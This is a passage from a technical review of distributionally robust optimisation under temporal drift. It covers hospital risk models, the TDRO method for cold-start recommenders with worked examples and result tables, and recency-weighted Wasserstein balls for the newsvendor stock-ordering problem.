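- **Hospital consultations:** Around 2019, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, stopped paying for a type of consultation. Among patients with heart failure, the share who received one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. Years in which Medicare paid for these consultations cannot be mixed to give a year in which it did not.
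- **The pandemic:** In 2020, 781 inputs changed in frequency. Office visits fell and remote appointments rose, while prescriptions for some chronic illnesses increased even as claims for those illnesses declined. Neither choosing more stable inputs nor filling in the missing ones solved the problem.

Ji and colleagues also searched for subgroups of patients for whom the old model had become worse, and found at least one in 93.0% of tasks. The search could use the outcome itself to define a subgroup, so a hospital could not always identify these patients in advance. The finding still points to a weakness of Group DRO over periods. The method controls only the average loss in each period, and that average may barely change if conditions shift for a small group of patients.

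The pandemic also caused most of the drift in a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed 7.2 million veterans and found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of high-risk patients who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while AUC remained stable.

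Most of that fall occurred because the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. If the score had kept its 2016 rates of detection and false alarms, the lower frequency alone would have reduced the share to about 14.9%. Retraining without the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift. Worst-case training could not have stopped the outcome from becoming rarer, and comparing AUCs would not have revealed the fall.

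Some of the researchers who had tested Group DRO on MIMIC-IV later found that a different approach did reduce the loss of accuracy. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the next day's medical codes in patients' records at Stanford, then used its internal representation of each patient as the input to simple classifiers. On tasks where accuracy declined noticeably, these classifiers' AUC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for classifiers that used counts of codes and test results.

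## Recommending new items as item features change: adding a trend to the worst case

In the intensive-care data, the share of long stays was higher in the last period than in any earlier one, so no mixture of past periods could match it. If drift has a direction, a modeller can try to build that direction into the objective. Lin and colleagues did this for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show each user, using a method called temporally distributionally robust optimisation (TDRO).

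Many recommenders use past clicks and purchases to learn a vector, or list of numbers, for every user and item, then recommend items whose vectors match the user's. A new item has no clicks, so it has no vector. This "cold-start" problem persists because catalogues keep growing. On YouTube, for example, people upload 500 hours of video every minute. The usual remedy is a network that computes a vector from an item's features, such as its thumbnail, category or description. The network trains on "warm" items, which appear in the training data, and then scores "cold" items, which do not.

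The remedy works less well when new items have different features from old ones. In a pandemic, for example, sellers may add many more sanitary products. Lin and colleagues plotted the features of thumbnails on a short-video platform in three successive periods and found that the average kept changing. A network trained by ERM fits the most common kinds of old item best, and those kinds may be rare among new items.

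### Which items to protect

Lin and colleagues start from Group DRO, using clusters of similar items as the groups. Like Sagawa and colleagues, they avoid balls around the training distribution because these can include implausible shifts.

They object to plain Group DRO because it concentrates on the group with the highest loss, while a different group may dominate the new items. The worst-group loss still bounds the average loss on the new items if they are a mixture of the old groups, but the bound can be very loose. For example, if the loss is 0.9 on a group that makes up 5% of the new items and 0.3 on the rest, the bound is 0.9 but the average loss is 0.33.

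### How TDRO sets the weights

TDRO groups the warm items into $K$ clusters by feature similarity, using K-means clustering. It also divides the interactions by date into $E$ consecutive periods. The periods depend on when each interaction happened, so a recent view of an old video counts as recent data. TDRO takes the worst case over the item groups and accounts for time only through a second term.

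At each training step, every group $j$ receives a score:

$$s_j = (1-\lambda)\,\bar L_j(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\Big\langle g_j,\ \sum_{e=1}^{E}\beta_e \sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i^e \Big\rangle, \qquad \beta_e = \exp(p\,e).$$

The first term is the worst-case factor, where $\bar L_j$ is group $j$'s average loss. The second is the shifting factor, where $g_j$ is the gradient of $\bar L_j$ and $g_i^e$ is the gradient of group $i$'s average loss in period $e$. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions.

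The shifting factor estimates how much a training step on group $j$ would lower the losses of all groups in all periods. A step of size $\alpha$ on group $j$ changes the parameters by $-\alpha g_j$, which lowers any other loss with gradient $g$ by about $\alpha\langle g_j, g\rangle$. The weights $\beta_e$ give later periods more influence, and a larger $p$ makes the weights rise more steeply. Lin and colleagues call the weighted sum of gradients the "shifting trend".

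The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two factors. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is Group DRO over kinds of item, and at $\lambda = 1$ it ignores which group has the highest loss. Lin and colleagues drop the step size $\alpha$ from the final formula, so the balance also depends on the size of the gradients, and the same $\lambda$ can give a strong trend term in one model and a weak one in another.

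TDRO then updates the weights as Group DRO does, but with the score $s_j$ in place of the loss. The rest of the training step is the same. Dividing the data by group and by period leaves few examples in each cell, so TDRO also replaces each group's loss with its running average over recent steps.

### Two groups and three periods

Suppose a clothing site's model has one parameter $\theta$, the weight it gives to bright colours. The site sells formal wear and sportswear, each with the same number of sales in every period. Shoppers' taste for bright colours is rising, so the best value of $\theta$ goes up by 1 per period in both groups. The loss is the squared distance from the best value, plus 1 for formal wear because those sales are noisier. At $\theta = 0$ the gradients are as follows:

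| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal wear: best $\theta$ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 5.67 |
| Formal wear: gradient | 6 | 4 | 2 | |
| Sportswear: best $\theta$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.67 |
| Sportswear: gradient | −2 | −4 | −6 | |
| Sum of gradients | 4 | 0 | −4 | |

Group DRO gives more weight to formal wear because it has the higher loss. This lowers $\theta$, which is the wrong direction if the trend continues.

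For TDRO, take $p = 0.2$ as an example. The period weights are 1.22, 1.49 and 1.82, and the weighted sum of gradients is $4(1.22) + 0 - 4(1.82) \approx -2.40$. The average gradient is 4 for formal wear and −4 for sportswear, so the shifting factors are −9.61 and 9.61. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are

$$s_{\text{formal}} = 0.9(5.67) - 0.96 = 4.14, \qquad s_{\text{sport}} = 0.9(4.67) + 0.96 = 5.16.$$

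Sportswear now has the higher score. If both weights start at 0.5 and their step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the weights become 0.47 for formal wear and 0.53 for sportswear, and the next step raises $\theta$ instead of lowering it.

### Scores for all, warm and cold items

Lin and colleagues tested TDRO on clothing sales from Amazon, data from a short-video platform (Micro-video) and a public dataset from another video service, Kwai. For the first two, they trained on the earliest 80% of interactions, tuned on the next 10% and tested on the last 10%. Kwai has no global timestamps, so they split it at random.

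The experiments compared nine existing cold-start recommenders and added TDRO to two of the best, CLCRec and GAR. CLCRec trains the vector from an item's features to match the one learned from its clicks, and GAR uses adversarial training to make the two kinds of vector hard to tell apart. The comparison also included S-DRO, a version of DRO for recommenders with smoothed losses, and InvRL, which looks for features whose relation to users' choices is stable.

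The table shows Recall@20, the percentage of the items a user later chose that the model had ranked in its top 20. The model ranked either all items, only warm items or only cold items.

| Dataset | Training | CLCRec: all | Warm | Cold | GAR: all | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ordinary | 1.06 | 2.00 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| | S-DRO | 1.21 | 2.37 | 1.44 | 0.78 | 1.89 | 1.32 |
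| | TDRO | 1.30 | 2.37 | 1.66 | 0.87 | 2.36 | 1.50 |
| Micro-video | Ordinary | 5.83 | 11.35 | 6.23 | 6.44 | 9.62 | 8.40 |
| | S-DRO | 6.56 | 11.73 | 7.19 | 6.26 | 8.94 | 8.74 |
| | TDRO | 7.03 | 11.80 | 7.61 | 7.11 | 11.04 | 9.47 |
| Kwai | Ordinary | 7.43 | 8.84 | 1.60 | 5.88 | 7.06 | 0.51 |
| | S-DRO | 6.61 | 7.87 | 1.72 | 5.79 | 6.90 | 0.50 |
| | TDRO | 8.41 | 10.16 | 1.86 | 5.98 | 7.19 | 0.52 |

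(The ablation below gives 8.14 instead of 8.41 for CLCRec with TDRO on all Kwai items. One of the two probably has its digits swapped.)

TDRO improved on ordinary training in every column. On the two datasets with a chronological split, recall on cold items rose by 13% to 23% in relative terms. The absolute gains are small because the task is hard. On Amazon, even the best model's top 20 included fewer than 2% of the cold items that users chose. On cold items in Kwai, InvRL scored slightly higher than TDRO, at 1.91% compared with 1.86%.

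S-DRO also raised recall on cold items in five of the six comparisons, so the objection to plain worst-case training is weaker in practice than in theory. With CLCRec on Micro-video, S-DRO achieved 0.96 of TDRO's 1.38-point gain. But on warm items, S-DRO did worse than ordinary training in four of the six comparisons.

TDRO improved recall on warm items as well as cold ones, with relative gains of 2% to 19% on warm items. When Lin and colleagues varied the strength of the trend term, $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 0.9 on the Amazon dataset, raising it tended to help cold items, but recall on warm items and on all items fell once $\lambda$ was too high. They suggest that the model then neglects small groups of warm items.

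The results on Kwai cast doubt on the explanation for these gains. TDRO raised CLCRec's recall there by about 15% on warm items and 16% on cold ones, and anticipating a trend can't explain that, because Kwai's random split leaves no drift between training and test data. The shifting factor also favours groups whose training steps help other groups, which would be useful even without drift.

### Removing each factor

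To see what each factor contributes, Lin and colleagues removed them one at a time from CLCRec with TDRO. These are the scores on cold items:

| Training | Amazon | Micro-video | Kwai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.35 | 6.23 | 1.60 |
| Shifting factor only | 1.57 | 6.87 | 1.45 |
| Worst-case factor only | 1.60 | 6.22 | 1.65 |
| Both (TDRO) | 1.66 | 7.61 | 1.86 |

The best evidence for the shifting factor comes from Micro-video. The worst-case factor alone did not help cold items there, and adding the shifting factor raised recall by 1.39 points. On Amazon, adding it raised recall by only 0.06 points. The comparison removes the whole shifting factor, so it doesn't separate the benefit of recent data from the benefit of helping all groups.

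The Micro-video result also depends on which worst-case method is used. On cold items, S-DRO scored 7.19% and TDRO's worst-case factor alone scored 6.22%. This 0.97-point gap is more than twice the 0.42 points by which full TDRO beat S-DRO.

### Small and large shifts

Lin and colleagues also measured how far the average features of each user's items moved between the training and test data, then sorted the users into three groups. Recall on all items was:

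| Shift in the user's items | Amazon: CLCRec | With TDRO | Micro-video: CLCRec | With TDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.18 | 2.54 | 11.31 | 13.21 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 1.10 | 5.03 | 5.98 |
| Large | 0.24 | 0.27 | 1.16 | 1.39 |

TDRO helped every group, but it did not make the model less sensitive to drift. With or without it, recall for users with a large shift was 10% to 11% of recall for users with a small one. Some of this gap may have other causes, since users whose tastes vary a lot are harder to predict anyway.

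A further experiment on Amazon split the test items into quarters by popularity. On cold items, TDRO raised recall for the worst-served quarter from 0.88% to 1.23% and for the most popular quarter from 0.88% to 1.25%. When the ranking included all items, the most popular quarter gained much more (1.68% to 1.95%) than the worst-served one (1.66% to 1.73%).

### What the trend term assumes

The shifting factor assumes that the next period will resemble the recent past more than the distant past, but it does not extrapolate. Its weighted sum of gradients is the gradient of an average loss over past periods, so its implied target is a mixture of those periods. With $p = 0.2$ and three periods, the mixture is 27% the first, 33% the second and 40% the third. Even with $p = 1$, the third period makes up only 67%. If a steady trend moves the data beyond anything seen in past periods, this target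 lags behind, as any mixture of those periods would.

The term was also meant to capture a group's growing popularity, but it responds to that growth only indirectly. In Lin and colleagues' formula, each $g_i^e$ comes from an average loss, and the groups' gradients are added without weighting by group size, so a group with 10,000 interactions in the last period counts no more than one with ten. Growth can still have some effect when training uses small batches, because a rare group is often missing from a batch and then contributes nothing.

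The clothing site shows what happens when the trend continues or reverses. TDRO settles, or circles, around the value of $\theta$ at which the two groups' scores are equal, which is 0.047 for $\lambda = 0.1$. Group DRO's solution is −0.125 and ERM's is 0. If taste keeps moving, the best values in the fourth period are 0 for formal wear and 4 for sportswear. If it reverts to the first period, they are −3 and 1. The excess losses, averaged over the two groups, are:

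| Method | $\theta$ | Trend continues | Return to period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | −0.125 | 4.52 | 0.77 |
| ERM | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| TDRO | 0.047 | 3.81 | 1.10 |
| Last period only | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

TDRO's loss is 0.70 lower than Group DRO's if the trend continues and 0.33 higher if it reverses, so its expected loss is lower when the probability of continuation is above about 0.32. TDRO improves little on ERM in either case, because its target is still close to the plain average of the past. A larger $\lambda$ would not change this much, because even at $\lambda = 1$ the solution is only 0.13, while the middle of the next period's best values is 2.

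TDRO also weakens the worst-case guarantee. In this example, the highest average loss of any group over the past is 5.18 for Group DRO, 5.67 for ERM and 5.86 for TDRO. The trend term shifts the model so far away from formal wear that its worst-group loss is higher than under ERM.

### Later work on trends and new items

Whether recommendation data have trends depends on the time scale. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ELBO_TDS*, found that features in 40 days of search logs from a large e-commerce platform fluctuated from day to day, but that the changes did not build up much over time. This evidence covers only short periods, and their limit on the fluctuations is loose, since for most items they report only that the standard deviation of the three-day click rate was less than four times its mean. If changes are temporary like this, giving the latest period more weight partly means fitting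 the latest fluctuation.

Zhu and colleagues' own method simulates the fluctuations by randomly altering training examples, for instance by slightly changing sales statistics or hiding part of a user's history. It trains the network to represent the altered versions similarly. In a two-week online test, the method raised the value of goods sold per user by 2.33%. During a major promotion, the accuracy of ordinary incremental training fell sharply, while this method was more stable and recovered faster. They did not compare it with DRO.

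Other recommenders look for patterns that stay the same. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) seeks stable causal relations and reports an average gain of 24% over its baselines under temporal shift. *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model* (2025) combines worst-case training with a model that gradually removes noise from the data, and this combination does well on recipe data split by date. DR-GNN, an earlier DRO method, also beat the other baselines on the same data.

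Recent systems still have difficulty recommending new (cold) items. Some recommenders now represent each item by a short code computed from its features and generate the code of the next item to recommend. *DREAM* (2026) reports that four such systems had recall near zero on cold items across three datasets. It attributes this to the codes being fixed before any user has responded to the item, and its method refines them. *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (2026) tests recommenders on a series of forward-sliding time windows. A similar test would suit TDRO, because a single split by date measures performance in only one future period, which may or may not continue the trend.

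Outside recommendation, the method most similar to TDRO is ADAPT, Xiong and colleagues' method for hospital records. Both are motivated by the concern that plain worst-case training can protect against the wrong change. Xiong and colleagues write that the maximin model's weighting "misaligned with the actual direction of temporal drift". ADAPT uses current data to determine which futures are plausible, while TDRO uses a recency-weighted sum of gradients. ADAPT also assumes that the inputs stay the same and only their relation to the outcome changes, whereas TDRO is meant for changes in the inputs.

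ADAPT's filter keeps a mixture of past and current models if its loss on held-out current data is at most

$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{loss of the current-year model} + \text{loss of the best mixture of past models}\big).$$

With the approximation that Xiong and colleagues use, the solution is the remaining candidate closest to the current-year model. If the current-year model has the lower of the two losses, it passes the filter and ADAPT returns it unchanged. The method therefore uses historical data only when they predict the present better than the current data alone, which can happen when current data are scarce. In simulations, ADAPT approached the current-only model as current data grew.

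Those simulations also included a sudden change halfway through 15 periods. All the methods lost accuracy when trained before the change and tested after it, but ADAPT lost it more slowly and had the highest median accuracy. ADAPT also outperformed pooling and maximin when models trained on earlier years in Boston were tested on 2020 patients in a second hospital system, Duke University's. Its average AUC there was 0.800, compared with 0.771 for pooling and 0.730 for maximin.

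## Ordering stock under changing demand: a robust set around recency-weighted data

TDRO's target is a mixture of past periods, so it lags behind a steady trend. A Wasserstein ball can extend beyond such mixtures because its distributions may contain values that never occurred. Keehan and colleagues worked out where to centre such a ball and how wide to make it when the data drift. They tested the method on the newsvendor problem, a standard model of ordering stock in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing the day's demand. The seller pays for every unsold copy and loses profit on every customer who leaves without one.

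The seller sees only one number per period, the demand. Group DRO over periods suits such data poorly because each period's average loss is the loss on a single observation, so the highest and lowest demand on record would determine the order.

### A ball around weighted observations

Let $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_T$ be the past demands, with $\xi_T$ the newest. The modeller gives each one a weight $w_t$, and the weights sum to one. The centre of the ball, $\hat P_w$, is the distribution in which demand equals $\xi_t$ with probability $w_t$. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a radius $\varepsilon$ of this centre:

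$$\mathcal{Q} = \{\,Q : W_p(Q, \hat P_w) \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The number $p$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance. Order 1, which we have used so far, is based on the plain average distance. For order $p$, we average the distances raised to the power $p$ and then take the $p$-th root, so a higher order gives long moves more weight. Moving all the probability by 1 unit gives a distance of 1 under either order. Moving a tenth of it by 10 units gives 1 under order 1, but about 3.2 under order 2.

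With equal weights and no drift, this is the standard method of *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015). If the radius is also zero, the set contains only the observed data and the method reduces to ERM.

Under drift, equal weights put the centre in the wrong place. To choose better weights, the modeller needs a limit on how far the next-period distribution can lie from that of each past period. A drift profile gives this limit for every age $k$, where the newest observation has age 1. If the distribution moves by at most $\rho$ per period, the limit is $k\rho$. A more general profile is $\rho k^{\eta}$, where $\eta = 1$ allows for steady movement in one direction and $\eta = 1/2$ describes the typical movement of a random walk, whose steps partly cancel out.

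These limits suit gradual change better than sudden change. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Keehan and colleagues use $\rho$ to limit the farthest any probability moves between consecutive distributions, not the average distance. If 5% of the probability suddenly jumps by 100 units and the rest stays put, the average move is 5 units, but $\rho$ must be at least 100.

### Sampling noise against outdated data

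Two quantities describe a choice of weights. The effective sample size is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}(w) = \frac{1}{\sum_t w_t^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision. It equals $T$ for equal weights and 1 if all the weight is on one observation. The weighted drift, for order 1 and a limit of $\rho$ per period, is $\rho D(w)$, where

$$D(w) = \sum_t w_t\,(T - t + 1)$$

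is the average age of the data. Including older observations raises the effective sample size, which reduces noise, but it also raises the weighted drift.

The main theorem bounds the chance that the next-period distribution falls outside the ball. For order 1 it gives

$$\Pr\big[\,W_1(\hat P_w, P_{T+1}) \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-c\,N_{\mathrm{eff}}(w)\,\big(\varepsilon - \rho D(w)\big)^2\Big).$$

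The weighted drift uses up part of the radius, and the remainder has to cover the sampling noise. This remainder can be smaller when the effective number of observations is larger. The formula applies once the remainder is large enough to cover the average sampling error. It also requires that demand has a known maximum and that the observations are independent, given their distributions. Real sales may violate the independence condition, for instance if customers who stock up one week buy less the next.

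The proof treats drift and sampling noise separately. It pairs each past observation with an imagined twin drawn from the next-period distribution. The drift limit allows a pairing in which an observation of age $k$ is at most $k\rho$ from its twin, so replacing the twins with the real data adds at most $\rho D(w)$ to the distance. The twins all come from the right distribution, so their only error is sampling noise. Changing one twin can alter the distance by at most its weight times the range of demand, so the squared weights determine how much the distance fluctuates.

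The bound is too loose to set the radius directly. Suppose demand ranges from 0 to 1,000 and the effective sample size is 20. With the constants in the December 2025 proof, a 95% guarantee needs a radius that exceeds the weighted drift by more than 270 units, over a quarter of the range. Keehan and colleagues use the theorem to choose the shape of the weights, and they set $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ by testing different values on past data.

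### The best weights

For a given radius, the best weights maximise $N_{\mathrm{eff}}(w)\,(\varepsilon - \rho D(w))^2$, which minimises the bound on the failure probability. Dividing this expression by $\rho^2$ shows that the best weights depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ only through the ratio $\varepsilon/\rho$, which is the radius measured in periods of drift.

Suppose the radius is three times the drift per period. With $\rho = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 3$, some possible choices are:

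| Weights, newest first | Effective sample size | Weighted drift | $N_{\mathrm{eff}}(\varepsilon - \rho D)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| 2/3, 1/3 | 1.8 | 1.33 | 5.0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 3.0 |

The optimal weights are 2/3 on the newest observation and 1/3 on the one before it. The third-newest observation gets no weight, because its distribution could be a full radius away from the next period's distribution.

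In general, Keehan and colleagues prove that the best weights have the form

$$w_t = \big(a_1 - a_2\,k^{\eta p}\big)_+, \qquad k = T - t + 1,$$

where the subscript $+$ means that negative values become zero, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants that depend on the radius and the drift. When $\eta p = 1$, the weights fall in a straight line. For order 1 and steady drift, they reach zero at the age where the possible drift equals the radius. When $\eta p$ is large, they stay nearly level for recent data and then drop sharply.

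Two familiar schemes are simpler. A window gives equal weight to the last $s$ observations and none to earlier ones. Exponential smoothing gives the newest observation a weight $\alpha$ and multiplies the weight by $1 - \alpha$ for each step back. For order 1 and steady drift, the best window length is about $(2\varepsilon/\rho - 1)/3$, rounded up or down, and the best decay rate with a long history is $\alpha = 3/(\varepsilon/\rho + 1)$. With a radius of 30 periods' drift, and $\rho = 1$, the schemes compare as follows:

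| Scheme | Effective sample size | Weighted drift | $N_{\mathrm{eff}}(\varepsilon - \rho D)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line to zero at age 30 | 22.1 | 10.3 | 8,555 |
| Window of 20 | 20.0 | 10.5 | 7,605 |
| Exponential, $\alpha = 0.097$ | 19.7 | 10.3 | 7,607 |
| Last observation only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 841 |

The window and exponential smoothing each reach 89% of the best value. Weighting 100 observations equally would give a weighted drift of 50.5, which alone exceeds the radius, so the theorem would provide no guarantee.

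Because the exact shape matters little, Keehan and colleagues recommend triangular weights, the straight line in the table, as a rule of thumb. These are exactly optimal for $\eta p = 1$. For $\eta p$ between 1 and 2, their efficiency is at least $125/128$, or about 98%. Efficiency here is the exponent in the bound divided by the best achievable exponent, so it does not directly measure the cost of the resulting orders.

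The figure of 98% comes from the upper end of the range, with $p = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, and assumes drift slow enough that the weights reach back over many periods. The optimal weights are then proportional to $1 - (k/s)^2$, where $s$ is the age at which they reach zero, and give an exponent of $8/15$ in units of $c\,s\,\varepsilon^2$. Triangular weights with the same cut-off give $25/48$, which is $125/128$ of the optimal exponent. With $\eta = 3$ the same calculation gives 94.5%, so the rule gets worse only slowly outside the stated range.

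### Why the radius cannot shrink to zero

Without drift, the effective sample size grows with the history, so the noise disappears and the radius can shrink towards zero. Under drift, even the newest observation is one period old, so the weighted drift is never below $\rho$. Using only that observation leaves the noise of a single data point, so reducing the noise requires older data, which adds drift.

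The smallest workable radius balances the two. If triangular weights reach back $s$ periods, their weighted drift is about $\rho s/3$, and the noise shrinks like $1/\sqrt{s}$. Suppose that the noise contributes $18/\sqrt{s}$, so that the radius must be at least $\rho s/3 + 18/\sqrt{s}$. Choosing the best $s$ for each rate of drift gives:

| Drift per period $\rho$ | Best reach $s$ | Weighted drift | Noise | Radius |
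|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| 1/8 | 36 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| 1/64 | 144 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

If the drift is eight times slower, the best reach quadruples and the radius halves. The radius is therefore proportional to the cube root of the drift. Observations older than $s$ don't help, so once the history is long enough, extending it doesn't change the radius.

This rule holds for moderate drift. When drift is fast, the best choice is to use only the newest observation, and the radius then grows in proportion to $\rho$. When drift is very slow and there are many items, a different kind of noise dominates. The order-1 distance between a sample and its true distribution shrinks only like $N^{-1/m}$ for $m > 2$ items. For ten items, halving this distance takes about 1,000 times as many observations, so slower drift reduces the radius much less than the cube-root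 rule suggests.

### A fixed distribution and a shrinking set

Some methods that update DRO over time address a different problem from drift. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization over Time* (Aigner, Bärmann and colleagues, 2023) assumes a fixed distribution that the modeller gradually learns. Each round reveals one independent draw from this distribution, which covers a finite list of scenarios for demand, travel times or costs. The ambiguity set starts as all possible distributions over the scenarios and then narrows around the observed frequencies, with a width that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{t}$. The robust decision therefore starts cautious and converges to the best decision for the true distribution.

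Their main contribution is a faster algorithm. Solving the full DRO problem every round can be slow, so the algorithm takes one gradient step that shifts probability towards costly scenarios, moves the result back into the current ambiguity set if necessary, and finds the best decision for those probabilities. They prove that, averaged over $T$ rounds, the worst-case cost of these decisions exceeds that of the exact DRO solutions by an amount that shrinks like $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. On their largest network-design problem, a round took 4.7 seconds, compared with 1,282 seconds for the exact solution. In another test, a simulated driver in Chicago took 3,661 rounds to settle on the route that was fastest on average.

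The same shrinkage would be harmful under drift. Suppose the probability of high demand is 0.2 for 5,000 rounds and 0.6 for the next 5,000. After all 10,000 rounds, the observed frequency is about 0.4. Aigner and colleagues' confidence intervals, at their overall confidence level of 90%, give a set from about 0.37 to 0.43, which excludes both the old probability and the current one. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) study a related online method that updates a Wasserstein ball around the data with every observation.

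### One ball for each period

A modeller could draw a separate ball around each data source and keep only the distributions that lie in all of them, instead of averaging the observations into one centre. Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* for cases such as a retailer that enters a new market and has sales records from several similar ones. The modeller needs some prior belief about how far each source is from the target. Rychener and colleagues find that the extra sources do not improve the guarantee without such a belief.

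Their objection to pooling also applies to drifting data. If demand has a standard deviation of 10 in each of two periods, with means of 100 and 120, the pooled data have a standard deviation of about 14, which overstates the spread in either period. The weighted centre that Keehan and colleagues use also overstates the spread, although recency weighting limits this.

With one observation per period, however, intersecting the balls works badly. Suppose that there is no drift and that demand is 10 or 20 with equal probability every day. Either observation is at an order-1 distance of 5 from the true distribution, so every ball needs a radius of at least 5 to contain it. After 1,000 days, the intersection still contains a constant demand of 15, along with every other distribution between 10 and 20 that has a mean of 15. Pooling the observations into one empirical distribution would give a centre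 very close to the true distribution, and the radius around it could be small.

Keehan and colleagues consider an even simpler case, in which demand never varies. All the balls then have the same centre, so their intersection is the smallest ball. But the seller doesn't know that demand is constant, so even the smallest radius must allow for the noise in a single observation. More days add more balls without shrinking any of them. To keep the overall guarantee, the seller must also divide the permitted failure probability among all the balls, which makes each one larger. Under drift, the radius for an observation of age $k$ must grow by a further $k\rho$.

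The intersection is also harder to compute. Rychener and colleagues prove that finding the worst case is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The problem becomes manageable if either the number of sources or the number of uncertain quantities is fixed, but neither is fixed in a long history of many products.

### What the ball does to an order

Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs the seller 4 and each leftover unit costs 1. The best order is the 80th percentile of the demand distribution, because one more unit would have a 20% chance of saving 4 and an 80% chance of costing 1, so the expected saving equals the expected cost. ERM applies this rule to the past data with equal weights, and exponential smoothing applies it with exponential weights.

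To find the worst case over a ball, we can let demand move away from each observation but charge a penalty $\lambda$ for the movement. For order 2 and a loss $\ell(\xi)$, the worst-case expected loss is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^2 + \sum_t w_t \max_{\xi}\big[\ell(\xi) - \lambda(\xi - \xi_t)^2\big]\Big\}.$$

If demand is far enough from its lower and upper limits for these to play no role, solving this for the newsvendor gives a simple answer:

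$$\text{robust order} = \text{weighted 80th percentile} + 0.75\,\varepsilon.$$

The ball thus adds a safety margin of three quarters of the radius. Suppose demand was 120 yesterday and 100 the day before, the weights are again 2/3 and 1/3, and the radius is 30. The weighted 80th percentile is then 120 and the robust order is 142.5. The margin is positive because shortages cost more than leftovers, and it would be zero if both cost the same.

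A ball of order 1 would add no margin to the order quantity. A unit of movement does the most damage when it raises demand that already exceeds the order quantity, which adds 4 to the cost whatever that quantity is. The worst-case cost is therefore the ordinary cost plus $4\varepsilon$, and the same order quantity minimises both. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) and *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) both note this equivalence. Keehan and colleagues use a ball of order 2 in their experiment, where the radius does affect the order quantity.

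### The newsvendor experiment

The December 2025 version of the paper describes the set-up for one item, with the same costs of 4 and 1. There are 1,000 potential customers. Each buys with a probability that is initially 0.1 in nine periods out of ten, on average, and initially 0.5 in the rest. Demand is around 100 at first, with occasional surges to around 500. Both probabilities follow random walks with steps of at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, average demand in either kind of period can move by up to 50 units per period and typically moves by about 20.

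The seller has 100 past observations. Every method except ERM has parameters to tune, and the seller tests different values by placing imaginary orders for the last 30 periods. The seller then uses the values with the lowest total cost to place one real order for the next period, and the researchers score that order against simulated demand.

The November 2026 version uses 3,000 simulations and extends the test to as many as ten items. For a single item, ERM had the lowest cost when the drift was small. Exponential smoothing and the weighted robust method can reproduce ERM with the right settings, but tuning does not always find them, so both did slightly worse. The intersection approach did worst. As the drift increased, ERM did poorly, and the weighted robust method had the lowest cost from moderate drift upwards. Triangular weights matched the optimal ones to within the standard error.

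The advantage over exponential smoothing grew with the number of items. With ten items, the weighted robust method cost about 11% less at $\delta = 0.05$ and about 15% less at $\delta = 0.1$. Across all the multi-item tests, which also included $\delta = 0.01$, it did at least as well as every other method, again to within the standard error. Part of the growth comes from the simulation's design, in which $\delta$ limits the step for each item separately, so ten items together move further per period than one.

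The weighted robust method differs from exponential smoothing in the shape of its weights and in its protection against the worst case, so these gains reflect both changes. Two results suggest that the worst-case protection accounts for much of the gain. The intersection approach, which protects against the worst case with a very different set, also improved relative to smoothing as the drift increased. The 89% efficiency of exponential weights also indicates that the two weighting schemes differ little in theory. A direct test would compare triangular weights with and without a radius.

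The safety margin can also help for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Tuning picks whichever radius would have cost least over the last 30 periods, so the resulting ball may not contain the next distribution with high probability. In the December 2025 set-up, the seller chose from about 900 combinations of radius and drift, compared with 31 decay rates for smoothing. Having more options makes it easier to fit chance patterns in 30 periods, and Keehan and colleagues gave this flexibility as the reason smoothing did slightly better at low drift in that version.

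The experiment used only simulated demand, and the drift suited the method because the size of its steps stayed the same throughout. Drift in the tuning periods was therefore a good guide to later drift. Real demand can also have seasons, lasting trends and sudden breaks. A margin tuned in a calm stretch would be too small after a break, and one tuned during a crisis would be too large once conditions settled.

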